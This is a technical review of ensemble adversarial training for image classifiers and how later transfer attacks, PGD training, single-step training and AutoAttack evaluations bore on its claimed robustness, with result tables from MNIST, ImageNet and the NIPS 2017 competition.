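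On MNIST, *Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* tested four architectures, A to D. A to C are convolutional, and D has four fully connected layers of 300 units. For each architecture, the paper compared ordinary FGSM training with two ensemble versions, one using a single pre-trained source of the same architecture and the other using three sources of different architectures. It then attacked each trained model with FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD images transferred from newly trained copies of all four architectures, for a total of 12 attacks. The table shows the highest error rate across these attacks, with the average in brackets.

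| Architecture | Single-step | Ensemble, one source | Ensemble, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% (7.7%) | 6.6% (5.2%) | 6.5% (4.3%) |
| B | 8.9% (5.5%) | 6.8% (5.3%) | 8.8% (5.1%) |
| C | 29.3% (18.7%) | 17.2% (10.7%) | 14.5% (8.4%) |
| D | 32.5% (23.5%) | 38.6% (28.0%) | 29.8% (15.6%) |

The method clearly helped A and C. It made less difference to B, which already included the input dropout that had limited masking.

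Training with one pre-trained source made D less robust, raising its highest error rate from 32.5% to 38.6% and also raising the average. Tramèr and colleagues had found that D stays close to linear and so is less prone to the degenerate solution, which would leave less for a separate source to fix. Three sources brought the average down to 15.6%, well below the single-step figure. For D, the variety of sources seems to have mattered more than their separation from the network being trained, the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues concluded from ImageNet.

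Architecture C probably still had some gradient masking. With one pre-trained source model, its error rate was only 1.9% under white-box FGSM but 17.2% under the worst transferred attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the transferred attacks include iterative ones, but the gap is wide enough to suggest masking.

MNIST is also an unusually easy test. More than 80% of the pixels in an average image are pure black or pure white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, a perturbation of up to 0.3 can change very few of the rounded values. Tramèr and colleagues did this with an ordinary network and no adversarial training, and its error rate under white-box I-FGSM was at most 11.4%. They then rotated the digits by 20 degrees. Both this network and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified more than 95% of the rotated digits correctly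 without an attack, but only 65% under attack. Good results on MNIST can therefore depend on most pixels being close to black or white, which isn't true of photographs.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The method was soon tested in a competition that its developers did not control. Google Brain ran it in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and some teams submitted attacks and others defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Attacks had no access to the defences they faced and could not query them. Each batch of 100 images had an L∞ perturbation limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, chosen at random. The organizers ran every attack against every defence, and a defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

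Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 took part as a baseline. In the first development round, it ranked first among 70 entries with a score of 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organizers had deliberately chosen easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly before any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by an average of only 2.6 points.

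Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so other teams could use its gradients to build attacks and could also build defences on top of it. The final round used 5,000 new images and had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. After the competition, the organizers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
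|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoisers in front of four networks | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The baseline fell from 95.3% to 77.3% between the two rounds. The attacks had improved, and teams could now aim them directly at the published network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the winning untargeted attack, which used eight networks, including all three that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with their method. The worst-case figure of 1.9% is close to what one would expect from a white-box attack.

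An average over many attacks can hide a complete failure against one of them, and a real opponent would be free to choose that one. A defence with 96% accuracy against 99 attacks and zero against another still averages 95%. The winning defence was nearly perfect against most attacks but kept only 11.8% accuracy under the worst one. The highest worst-case accuracy of any entry was 53.6%, from a defence that made random changes to each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2.

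Tramèr and colleagues observed that, in contrast to the winner, the defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Liao and colleagues, who built the winning defence, two of its four networks were also ensemble-trained. The baseline, which used only ensemble training, did worse than every other defence in the table. The random changes probably account for much of the 53.6%.

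*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which describes the second-placed defence, gives a plausible reason why combining randomization with ensemble adversarial training worked. Iterative attacks fit an image's exact position so closely that shifting the image by a single pixel can make them fail. Single-step attacks survive the shift, but the ensemble-trained network resists them. The combination may not hold up against an attacker who plans for both parts.

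Kurakin and colleagues report a similar effect from one team's tests of the median filter, which replaces each pixel with a middle value from its neighbourhood. The team tested it on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. On images made using that network and three other adversarially trained ones, the network misclassified 94% without the filter and 31% with it. On images made using seven undefended networks, the filter raised the error rate from 24% to 31%. The filter therefore seems to have disrupted perturbations tuned to the network without making the network more robust in general. The attacker in these tests had not allowed for the filter.

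Attackers who know about such additions can include them when computing the gradient. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) applied standard PGD to the winning team's denoiser and the classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

The competition also produced evidence that the ensemble-trained networks were vulnerable to transferred attacks, which they were meant to resist. The runner-up in both attack tracks made its untargeted images on seven networks and tested them on two held-out, ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks. At a budget of 16/255, the images fooled those two networks 63% and 58% of the time.

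## Since late 2017: transfer attacks that defeat ensemble-trained models

Tramèr and colleagues later added a sentence to their abstract conceding that newer black-box attacks "could significantly enhance transferability and reduce the accuracy of our models". Their claim of black-box robustness had relied on iterative attacks transferring badly, but from October 2017 on, other researchers found several ways to make them transfer well.

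### Why plain iterative attacks transfer badly

An iterative attack follows the gradients of one network, the source, and part of what it finds is specific to that network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares making an adversarial image to training a model: an image that fits the source too closely does badly on other networks, just as an overfitted model does badly on new data. Networks trained on the same photographs have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has regions near an image that it misclassifies and the others don't. An attack that always moves in the direction that increases the loss fastest can easily end in one of these regions.

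FGSM, by contrast, takes a single large step that fits the source model too loosely, so it often fails to fool even that model. For images made on an ordinary Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Ten-step I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. I-FGSM sometimes transfers better, though: images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 35.8% of the time with I-FGSM and 32.7% with FGSM.

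Neither attack was very effective against the three networks that Tramèr and colleagues had released. Later papers call the two Inception v3 networks Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, and the Inception ResNet v2 network IncRes-v2ens. The 3 and 4 are the number of sources, including the network itself. The three networks misclassified 7.5%, 6.4% and 4.1% of the I-FGSM images, respectively.

### Momentum

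The first remedy was to give the attack a memory. The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum g of the gradients it has seen and steps in the direction of the sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the attack is plain I-FGSM, and at μ = 1, which worked best, every past gradient counts equally.

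Suppose the normalized gradient at one pixel is +3, −1, +3 and −1 (in some small unit) over four steps. I-FGSM uses only the signs, so the pixel goes up, down, up and down, ending where it started. With momentum (μ = 1), the running sums are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel goes up every time. The paper found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which may carry the image past regions where only the source model misclassifies it. It also offers a simpler explanation, that the image changes more in L2 distance when the steps don't cancel out.

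Adversarial images made on Inception v3 with momentum fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, more than twice the rate for I-FGSM. The attack was much less effective against the ensemble-trained networks. It fooled IncRes-v2ens less than 16% of the time, whichever undefended network the images were made on.

### Random transformations

People who train image classifiers often resize, crop or rotate the training pictures at random so that the network doesn't memorize them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, did the same to the attack:

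xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(T(xₜ; p), y)) )

With probability p, T enlarges the 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, which makes it less likely to overfit the source model. A higher p improves transfer but weakens the attack on the source model. Xie and colleagues mostly used p = 0.5.

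Input diversity combines easily with momentum. On images made with Inception v3, it raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5% without momentum and from 36.6% to 63.9% with momentum.

The second-placed defence in the 2017 competition had also used random resizing and padding, applying them to images before passing them to IncRes-v2ens. Xie had worked on both this defence and the input diversity attack. Using the competition's range of perturbation budgets and the winning attack's eight source networks, Xie and colleagues found that input diversity raised the success rate against the defence from 45.7% to 69.8%. IncRes-v2ens was one of the eight sources, so the attack accounted for both the random transformations and the network.

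### Smoothed gradients

Neither method targeted adversarial training in particular. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that maps of the image regions that most influence a network's answer looked alike for ordinary networks but different for defended ones. A perturbation tuned to the regions an ordinary network uses might therefore miss those that matter to a defended one.

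Their answer was to look for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would need 225 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues replaced them with one gradient, blurred by a 15 × 15 grid of weights, W:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(x, y))

The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours. Any gradient attack, including MI-FGSM and input diversity, can use the same blurring with almost no extra computation.

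The derivation of this shortcut is weaker than the results. It assumes that a shifted copy has the same gradient as the original at every pixel. But if small shifts don't change a network's loss, its gradient shifts along with the image. Shifting the gradients back and averaging them would then return the original gradient, with no blur. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss hardly changes under small shifts, but that doesn't establish how the gradients behave.

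Blurring may instead work simply because it makes the perturbation smooth. In tests on face recognition, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measured the share of each perturbation's energy that lies in coarse patterns rather than fine grain. It was 35.8% for momentum, 49.2% for input diversity and 90.8% for the translation-invariant attack. Ensemble-trained networks were trained on single-step examples made without blurring, so they may have become resistant to fine-grained noise but stayed vulnerable to smoother changes. This conjecture fits most of the results.

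With Inception v3 as the source, blurring a single FGSM step raised the success rate from 15.6% to 28.2% on Inc-v3ens3 and from 7.0% to 22.3% on IncRes-v2ens. Among undefended models, the rate rose only from 35.9% to 37.3% on Inception v4, but from 49.7% to 62.0% on the older VGG-16. Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 blur for undefended targets.

### Several sources at once

The remaining method, which makes each image against several networks at once, is older than the defence. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed it in November 2016 in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. An image that fools all the networks is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the method to make targeted examples that other networks assigned to the chosen class, which had almost never happened before, and to attack Clarifai, a commercial image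 classifier.

The momentum attack does this by averaging the networks' logits before computing the loss:

z(x) = Σₖ wₖ · zₖ(x), with Σₖ wₖ = 1

Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. Images made on three undefended networks fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

On medical images, the number of source models may matter more than the update rule. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared seven attacks on such images. The single-source attacks, from FGSM to refined momentum methods, all transferred 80.5% to 81.4% of the time, while the multi-source attack transferred 92.3% of the time.

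### The attack tracks of the 2017 competition

The NIPS 2017 competition had separate tracks for untargeted and targeted attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, each attack program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images, and its score was the share of images it got past a defence, averaged over all defences. The team behind the momentum attack won both tracks.

In the untargeted track the winner scored 78.2% and the runner-up 77.7%, compared with 34.6% for the organizers' FGSM baseline. These scores overstate how well the attacks transfer, because the winner's source models included all three ensemble-trained networks and most of the final defences built on one of them, IncRes-v2ens. The winning attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up succeeded at least 34.1% of the time against every defence, the best worst-case result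 in the track. It averaged gradients over small random distortions of the image, similar to input diversity, and began with a random step like the one in R+FGSM.

Targeted attacks did much worse. The winner scored 40.2%, and every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. The winning team had seen no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it attacked the networks that defenders were most likely to use. Another team measured hit rates close to zero when it tried targeted images made on one network against another. Most of the 40.2% therefore probably came from defences that contained one of the attacked networks.

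### Success rates on the three released networks

The table below lists results from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (the 2017 rows), Xie and colleagues (2018) and Dong and colleagues (2019). "Filtered" means the researchers kept only images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The "six others" are four undefended networks and the two ensemble-trained ones that were not the target.

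| Year | Attack | Source | Budget and images | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FGSM | Inception v3 | 16/255; 1,000 filtered | 11.3% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| 2017 | I-FGSM | Inception v3 | same | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| 2017 | Momentum | Inception v3 | same | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| 2017 | Momentum | Six others | same | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| 2018 | Momentum | Inception v3 | 15/255; 5,000 filtered | 8.9% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
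| 2018 | Momentum, input diversity | Inception v3 | same | 14.3% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 2018 | Momentum | Six others | same | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| 2018 | Momentum, input diversity | Six others | same | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| 2019 | Momentum | Inception v3 | 16/255; 1,000 from the competition | 20.5% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| 2019 | Input diversity | Inception v3 | same | 24.2% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| 2019 | Input diversity, blurred | Inception v3 | same | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
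| 2019 | Input diversity | Four undefended | same | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| 2019 | Input diversity, blurred | Four undefended | same | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

Rows from the same year are comparable, apart from small differences in the number of steps, but rows from different years are not. In the three rows for the momentum attack from Inception v3, it fooled Inc-v3ens3 8.9%, 15.1% and 20.5% of the time. A fourth paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), reports 22.9%. The budget, the step size and the choice of images can evidently more than double the result, so a lead of ten points over another paper's figure is weak evidence of a stronger attack.

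The rows with Inception v3 as the only source also overstate the defence's robustness, because all three networks had trained on adversarial examples made on an ordinary Inception v3. When Xie and colleagues made their images on a 152-layer ResNet instead, the attack combining momentum and input diversity had success rates of 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0%.

The last row shows the most damaging result. Its 78.0% success rate leaves 22.0% accuracy, so it is almost certainly the source of the 22% that Tramèr and colleagues cited in their 2020 update. The attacker used only undefended networks and no knowledge of the defence. At ten steps on four networks, each image required 40 gradient computations and no queries.

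The budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. In the 2017 experiments, attacks' success rates on other networks grew roughly in proportion to the budget, so all these rates would be lower at 4/255 or 8/255.

### Results since 2022

Success rates have continued to rise. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports 98.0%, 97.2% and 95.0% on the three networks, again using four undefended source models. An attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reached 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% using only two source models, Inception v3 and v4.

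A transfer attack can succeed with a single source network if that network is well chosen. The residual perturbation attack of 2025 fooled Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 75.2% and 72.6% of the time when it crafted its examples on a 50-layer ResNet, but only 42.3% and 44.3% of the time when it used Inception v3. In the same tests, the momentum attack of 2017 reached 43.1% and 42.1% from the ResNet. Switching the source from Inception v3 to the ResNet therefore raised the newer attack's success rate about as much as switching from the 2017 attack to the 2025 one did on the ResNet.

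Many of the claimed improvements shrink in side-by-side tests. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, usually with a 50-layer ResNet as the source, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and the same 1,000 images. Some newer methods failed to beat older baselines. Averaged over 13 targets, the momentum attack succeeded 38.3% of the time, and several later gradient-based attacks scored between 31% and 38%. The better new attacks are a real advance, though, and one called GRA averaged 67.9%.

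The benchmark leaves out the ensemble-trained networks but includes two other defences, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition and an adversarially trained network. I-FGSM fooled the denoiser 5.9% of the time, momentum 17.9% and GRA 73.6%. Against the adversarially trained network, the same three attacks scored 39.7%, 40.6% and 49.7%, counting images that it misclassifies without any attack. The denoiser looked much safer than the adversarially trained network under the weakest attack but much less safe under the strongest, so its result depended far more on which attack was used. The ensemble-trained networks resemble the denoiser in this respect.

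Researchers still use the three ensemble-trained models as hard targets. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (September 2026) tests its attack on all of them and lists them as "robust ensembles", although each is a single network.

### How much protection was left

These attacks also do more damage to undefended networks, so success rates on the defended networks alone don't show whether the training helped. The next table pairs each ensemble-trained network with an undefended one of the same architecture.

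| Year | Attack and source | Inception v3, undefended | Inc-v3ens3 | Inception ResNet v2, undefended | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Momentum, ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 18.2% | 42.2% | 9.0% |
| 2018 | Momentum and input diversity, ResNet-152 | 78.9% | 35.2% | 74.8% | 19.0% |
| 2018 | Momentum and input diversity, six others | 80.7% | 44.6% | 80.7% | 39.4% |
| 2019 | Input diversity, ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 24.1% |
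| 2019 | Input diversity, blurred, ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 56.1% | 73.2% | 49.5% |

The ensemble-trained network does better in every row. Against momentum and input diversity from a single source model, IncRes-v2ens failed on 19.0% of images and its undefended counterpart on 74.8%, a gap of 56 points. That is a large benefit against attacks published after the network was trained. The gap was still 24 points under the blurred attack. In the 2025 tests, the best attack from a 50-layer ResNet fooled the undefended Inception v3 88.8% of the time and Inc-v3ens3 75.2%.

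The method also did well in the Adversarial Vision Challenge at the same conference in 2018, where attackers could query the defences and tried to fool them with the smallest possible L2 change. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in the targeted track, reports, citing personal correspondence, that most of the winning defences used variations of ensemble adversarial training.

Ensemble adversarial training made networks harder to fool by transfer, so an attacker had to use better methods or more source networks. But those methods are public and need little compute, and attacks built on four ordinary networks reach success rates of 95% or more, so the training gives very little protection against someone who uses them.

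### Were these attackers "much stronger"?

Tramèr and colleagues' theorem guarantees a low error rate only if the future attacker is not "much stronger" than those used in training. The results show roughly how badly that condition failed. In the original tests, the worst transferred attack gave IncRes-v2ens an error rate of 27.0%. In 2019 the error rate was 78.0%, on images that were, if anything, easier. If 27% is a fair stand-in for the error on the training attacks, the other terms of the bound must add up to at least 0.51. Most of that is the discrepancy, which can't exceed 1, unless the terms that shrink with more training data were still large. The theorem still holds, but a bound that loose guarantees almost nothing.

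"Stronger" is also a misleading word for the blurring attack, which was different from the attacks used in training. The formal condition measures that difference. Momentum from a single source was clearly stronger than I-FGSM against undefended networks, but the ensemble-trained networks mostly withstood it. Blurring had more effect on the ensemble-trained networks. With ResNet-152 as the source, it doubled the success rate on IncRes-v2ens, from 24.1% to 49.5%. It lowered or barely changed the rate on the three undefended Inception networks and raised it by 10 to 11 points on two other undefended networks. Against its own source, a blurred FGSM step did slightly worse than an ordinary one, at 75.4% compared with 79.6%.

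Nobody could have calculated the discrepancy in 2017, because its definition includes the future attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested the multi-source attack and found no gain, and later results suggest that their test was sound. Against Inc-v3ens3, FGSM's success rate was 14.6% from the best single source and 15.4% from six. With momentum, the rates were 26.1% and 37.6%. Extra sources helped much more when combined with momentum, and the momentum attack appeared five months after the first version of their paper.

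However, these attacks used familiar techniques. Momentum had been standard in optimization since the 1960s, and random resizing was routine in training. Tramèr and colleagues also knew that white-box iterative attacks still defeated their networks, so adversarial examples existed within the perturbation budget for many images. The networks were safe only if attackers without access to them failed to find those examples, and a defender in 2017 had good reason to expect that transfer attacks would improve.

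## Since 2017: white-box iterative attacks and training against them

An attacker who has a network's weights can attack it directly instead of relying on adversarial examples that transfer from another network. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that ensemble adversarial training is not an effective defence against such an attacker, because projected gradient descent (PGD) reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained that way. Their own method trains a network on PGD examples made with its current weights.

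### Training on PGD examples

Each training step adds random noise within the perturbation budget to a batch of images, runs several PGD steps against the current network, and updates the weights using the resulting images and their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale.

This directly addresses the degenerate minimum, in which the training loss is low only because the training attack is weak. In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss dips as the pixel brightens and then rises to 3.0 at the edge of a budget of 0.1. Suppose the loss starts to rise at 0.01. FGSM always starts at the original image, so it always moves the wrong way. PGD starts at a random point between −0.1 and 0.1. That point lies past the dip 45% of the time, and from there the gradient leads to the adversarial example. Each pass through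 the data draws a new starting point, so the chance that PGD never finds the adversarial example in ten passes is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Once PGD finds it, training has to lower the loss there.

A random start alone would be enough in this example. The extra steps help when the loss surface curves elsewhere within the perturbation budget, because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and can change direction. PGD could still fail on a network whose high-loss points are hard to reach from almost every start. Mądry and colleagues saw little sign of this, since their many restarts all ended with similar losses. Training on one endpoint should therefore be nearly as good as training on another.

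The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained on PGD examples assigned every image the same class, even though the same architecture worked with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider. The table gives its accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
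| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained model reached 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

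### Ensemble-trained and PGD-trained networks on ImageNet

*Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which brought PGD training to ImageNet, also tested an ensemble-trained network against white-box attacks. It ran eight targeted attacks, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to 10 steps, and reported each network's lowest accuracy across the eight.

| Training | Lowest white-box accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% |
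| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 1.5% |
| PGD adversarial training | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

Ensemble training had added almost no robustness. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) found much the same with untargeted attacks at half that budget. Five PGD steps at 8/255 changed the prediction on 98.7% of images for an ensemble-trained Inception v3 and on 97.9% for one with ordinary single-step training. These figures support Tramèr and colleagues' earlier statement, made without numbers, that the two kinds of training do about equally badly against white-box iterative attacks.

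The 3.9% in the table understates how well PGD training can work on ImageNet, because that run was a poor test of the method. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained ResNets on PGD examples and attacked them under nearly the same conditions, with random target classes, a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps. A 101-layer ResNet kept 49.7% accuracy and a 152-layer one kept 52.5%. Adding layers that smooth noise in the network's internal features raised the 152-layer ResNet's accuracy to 55.7%.

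Xie and colleagues used much more computation, with 30 PGD steps per update. They trained only on adversarial images, while the earlier run had mixed in clean ones. Training the 101-layer network took about 38 hours on 128 GPUs. They did not test which of these differences mattered most.

The comparison with ensemble training is also inexact because it compares ResNets with an Inception network. But a ResNet isn't robust by itself. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, a 101-layer ResNet trained with label smoothing kept only 1.6% accuracy under white-box PGD, so the gap between about 1% and about 50% at the same budget must come mostly from the training.

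*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested eight ImageNet models against the same untargeted white-box attacks, including an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The PGD-trained ResNet with denoising layers was clearly the most robust.

Ensemble training did better against transferred images. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the worst black-box attack left the ensemble-trained Inception v3 with 47.1% accuracy and the PGD-trained network with 36.5%. The images that most damaged the ensemble-trained network came from a source network trained with logit pairing on multi-step attacks. The ensemble-trained network's previous worst accuracy was 66.6%, against images from networks without such training. An attacker can therefore lower accuracy much further by training the source network adversarially, which the original evaluation of ensemble training did not test.

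### An attack that stopped too early

Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with an added penalty that grows with the difference between a network's logits on a clean image and on its adversarial version. Its 27.9% accuracy under attack seemed to be a large improvement on plain PGD training.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' test code reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the network's accuracy under targeted attack was 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Engstrom et al. tested the models that the developers had released, but the developers told them that the 27.9% came from unreleased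 models, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may not describe the same network.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image, which resembles the curvature that single-step training produces. PGD can still find adversarial examples there, but it needs more steps, so an attack with a small, fixed number of steps ends too early. When Xie and colleagues attacked their own network, its accuracy fell from 55.7% after 10 steps to 42.6% after 2,000, a substantial drop but far smaller than the collapse of logit pairing.

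### The return of single-step training

PGD training was expensive enough that researchers kept looking for a cheaper method. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter went back to a single gradient step from a random start, which Tramèr and colleagues had tried on MNIST without success. They changed the starting point and the size of the step:

δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel

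δ = Clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y)) ), with α = 1.25ε

Clip again keeps every change within ε. In R+FGSM, the random step and the gradient step cancelled out on about half the pixels, so the average change was 0.5ε. The new rule still computes the gradient at a random point, but 62.5% of pixels change by the full ε and the average change is about 0.86ε, so the training examples are much closer to full strength.

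After six minutes of training, Wong and colleagues reported about 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, close to what Mądry and colleagues had obtained by training with seven-step PGD. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reported 43% after 12 hours of training, but at a budget of only 2/255.

The ImageNet result has held up reasonably well under stronger attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested an ImageNet model that appears to come from this work. It had 27.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255, compared with 32.2% for an adversarially trained model from Mądry's laboratory. Single-step training can evidently produce real robustness, which seemed unlikely given the 2017 results.

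But Wong and colleagues also found that a network trained with single-step attacks could gain robustness steadily for many passes through the data and then lose all of it within a short time. They called this catastrophic overfitting, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the same collapse on CIFAR-10. To guard against it, Wong and colleagues periodically ran PGD on a few training images and stopped training when accuracy on them fell.

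Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start does not prevent the collapse. They attribute its benefit mainly to a smaller average perturbation, with the randomness itself mattering little. This fits the arithmetic above, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε and the new rule by only 0.86ε. The straight-line approximation tends to be more accurate over a smaller step.

They traced the collapse itself to a loss of local linearity: the gradient at the image stops resembling the gradient at other points within the budget. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss, called GradAlign:

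Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget and cos is cosine similarity, so the penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way. With this penalty, single-step training no longer collapsed in their experiments, which is good evidence that misaligned gradients help cause the collapse.

Catastrophic overfitting looks like the degenerate minimum described in 2017, observed as training reaches it. The later work shows that a network may be robust before it moves to the degenerate solution. Pan's experiments suggest that the single-step loss barely changes during this move, so training does not reverse it. PGD training avoids the problem because its loss rises when the network loses robustness.

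### AutoAttack's four attacks

By 2020, robustness evaluations had failed because of saturated logits, a poor starting point, too few steps, or unhelpful gradients. Each of AutoAttack's four attacks guards against some of these problems.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It adjusts its step size when progress stalls, so it can expose defences that look robust only because an attack was run with a bad step size.

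The second is Auto-PGD with a loss that the scale of the logits doesn't affect. In its untargeted form this is

DLR = −( z_y − largest other logit ) / ( largest logit − third-largest logit )

If an image has logits of 5, 0 and −5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/10 = −0.5. After defensive distillation at T = 100, the logits might be 500, 0 and −500, and the loss is still −500/1,000 = −0.5. Cross-entropy would have given a gradient of zero in the second case. This attack therefore avoids the zero gradients that hid the adversarial examples of distilled networks.

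The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the nearest point at which the predicted class changes, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It can succeed where a loss-based search gets stuck. Square Attack uses no gradients, which makes it the main safeguard against masked gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps a change if the model's outputs show that it helped, and repeats this for thousands of queries.

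No fixed sequence of attacks suits every defence. If a defence passes the image through a step that has no useful gradient, attackers often run the real step forwards but use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the step is random, they average the gradient over many runs. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used the approximation technique against defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. Under attack on ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 defended by one compression method had 16.3% accuracy when the restored images looked artificial and 34.5% when they looked realistic. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the advantage. They may be right, but they normally ran PGD for only 10 steps, and logit pairing had also looked strong against 10 steps.

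### Minimum-norm attacks and accuracies in 2026

AutoAttack measures a model's robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, and the ranking of two models can depend on the budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more robust than plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15.

Scionis and colleagues report robust accuracy as a curve across perturbation budgets instead of a single number. Their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 (out of 255), robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. One run therefore covers every budget. They used 17 models to choose a combination of attacks and then tested it on 13 other models, allowing up to 12,000 passes through the model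 per image.

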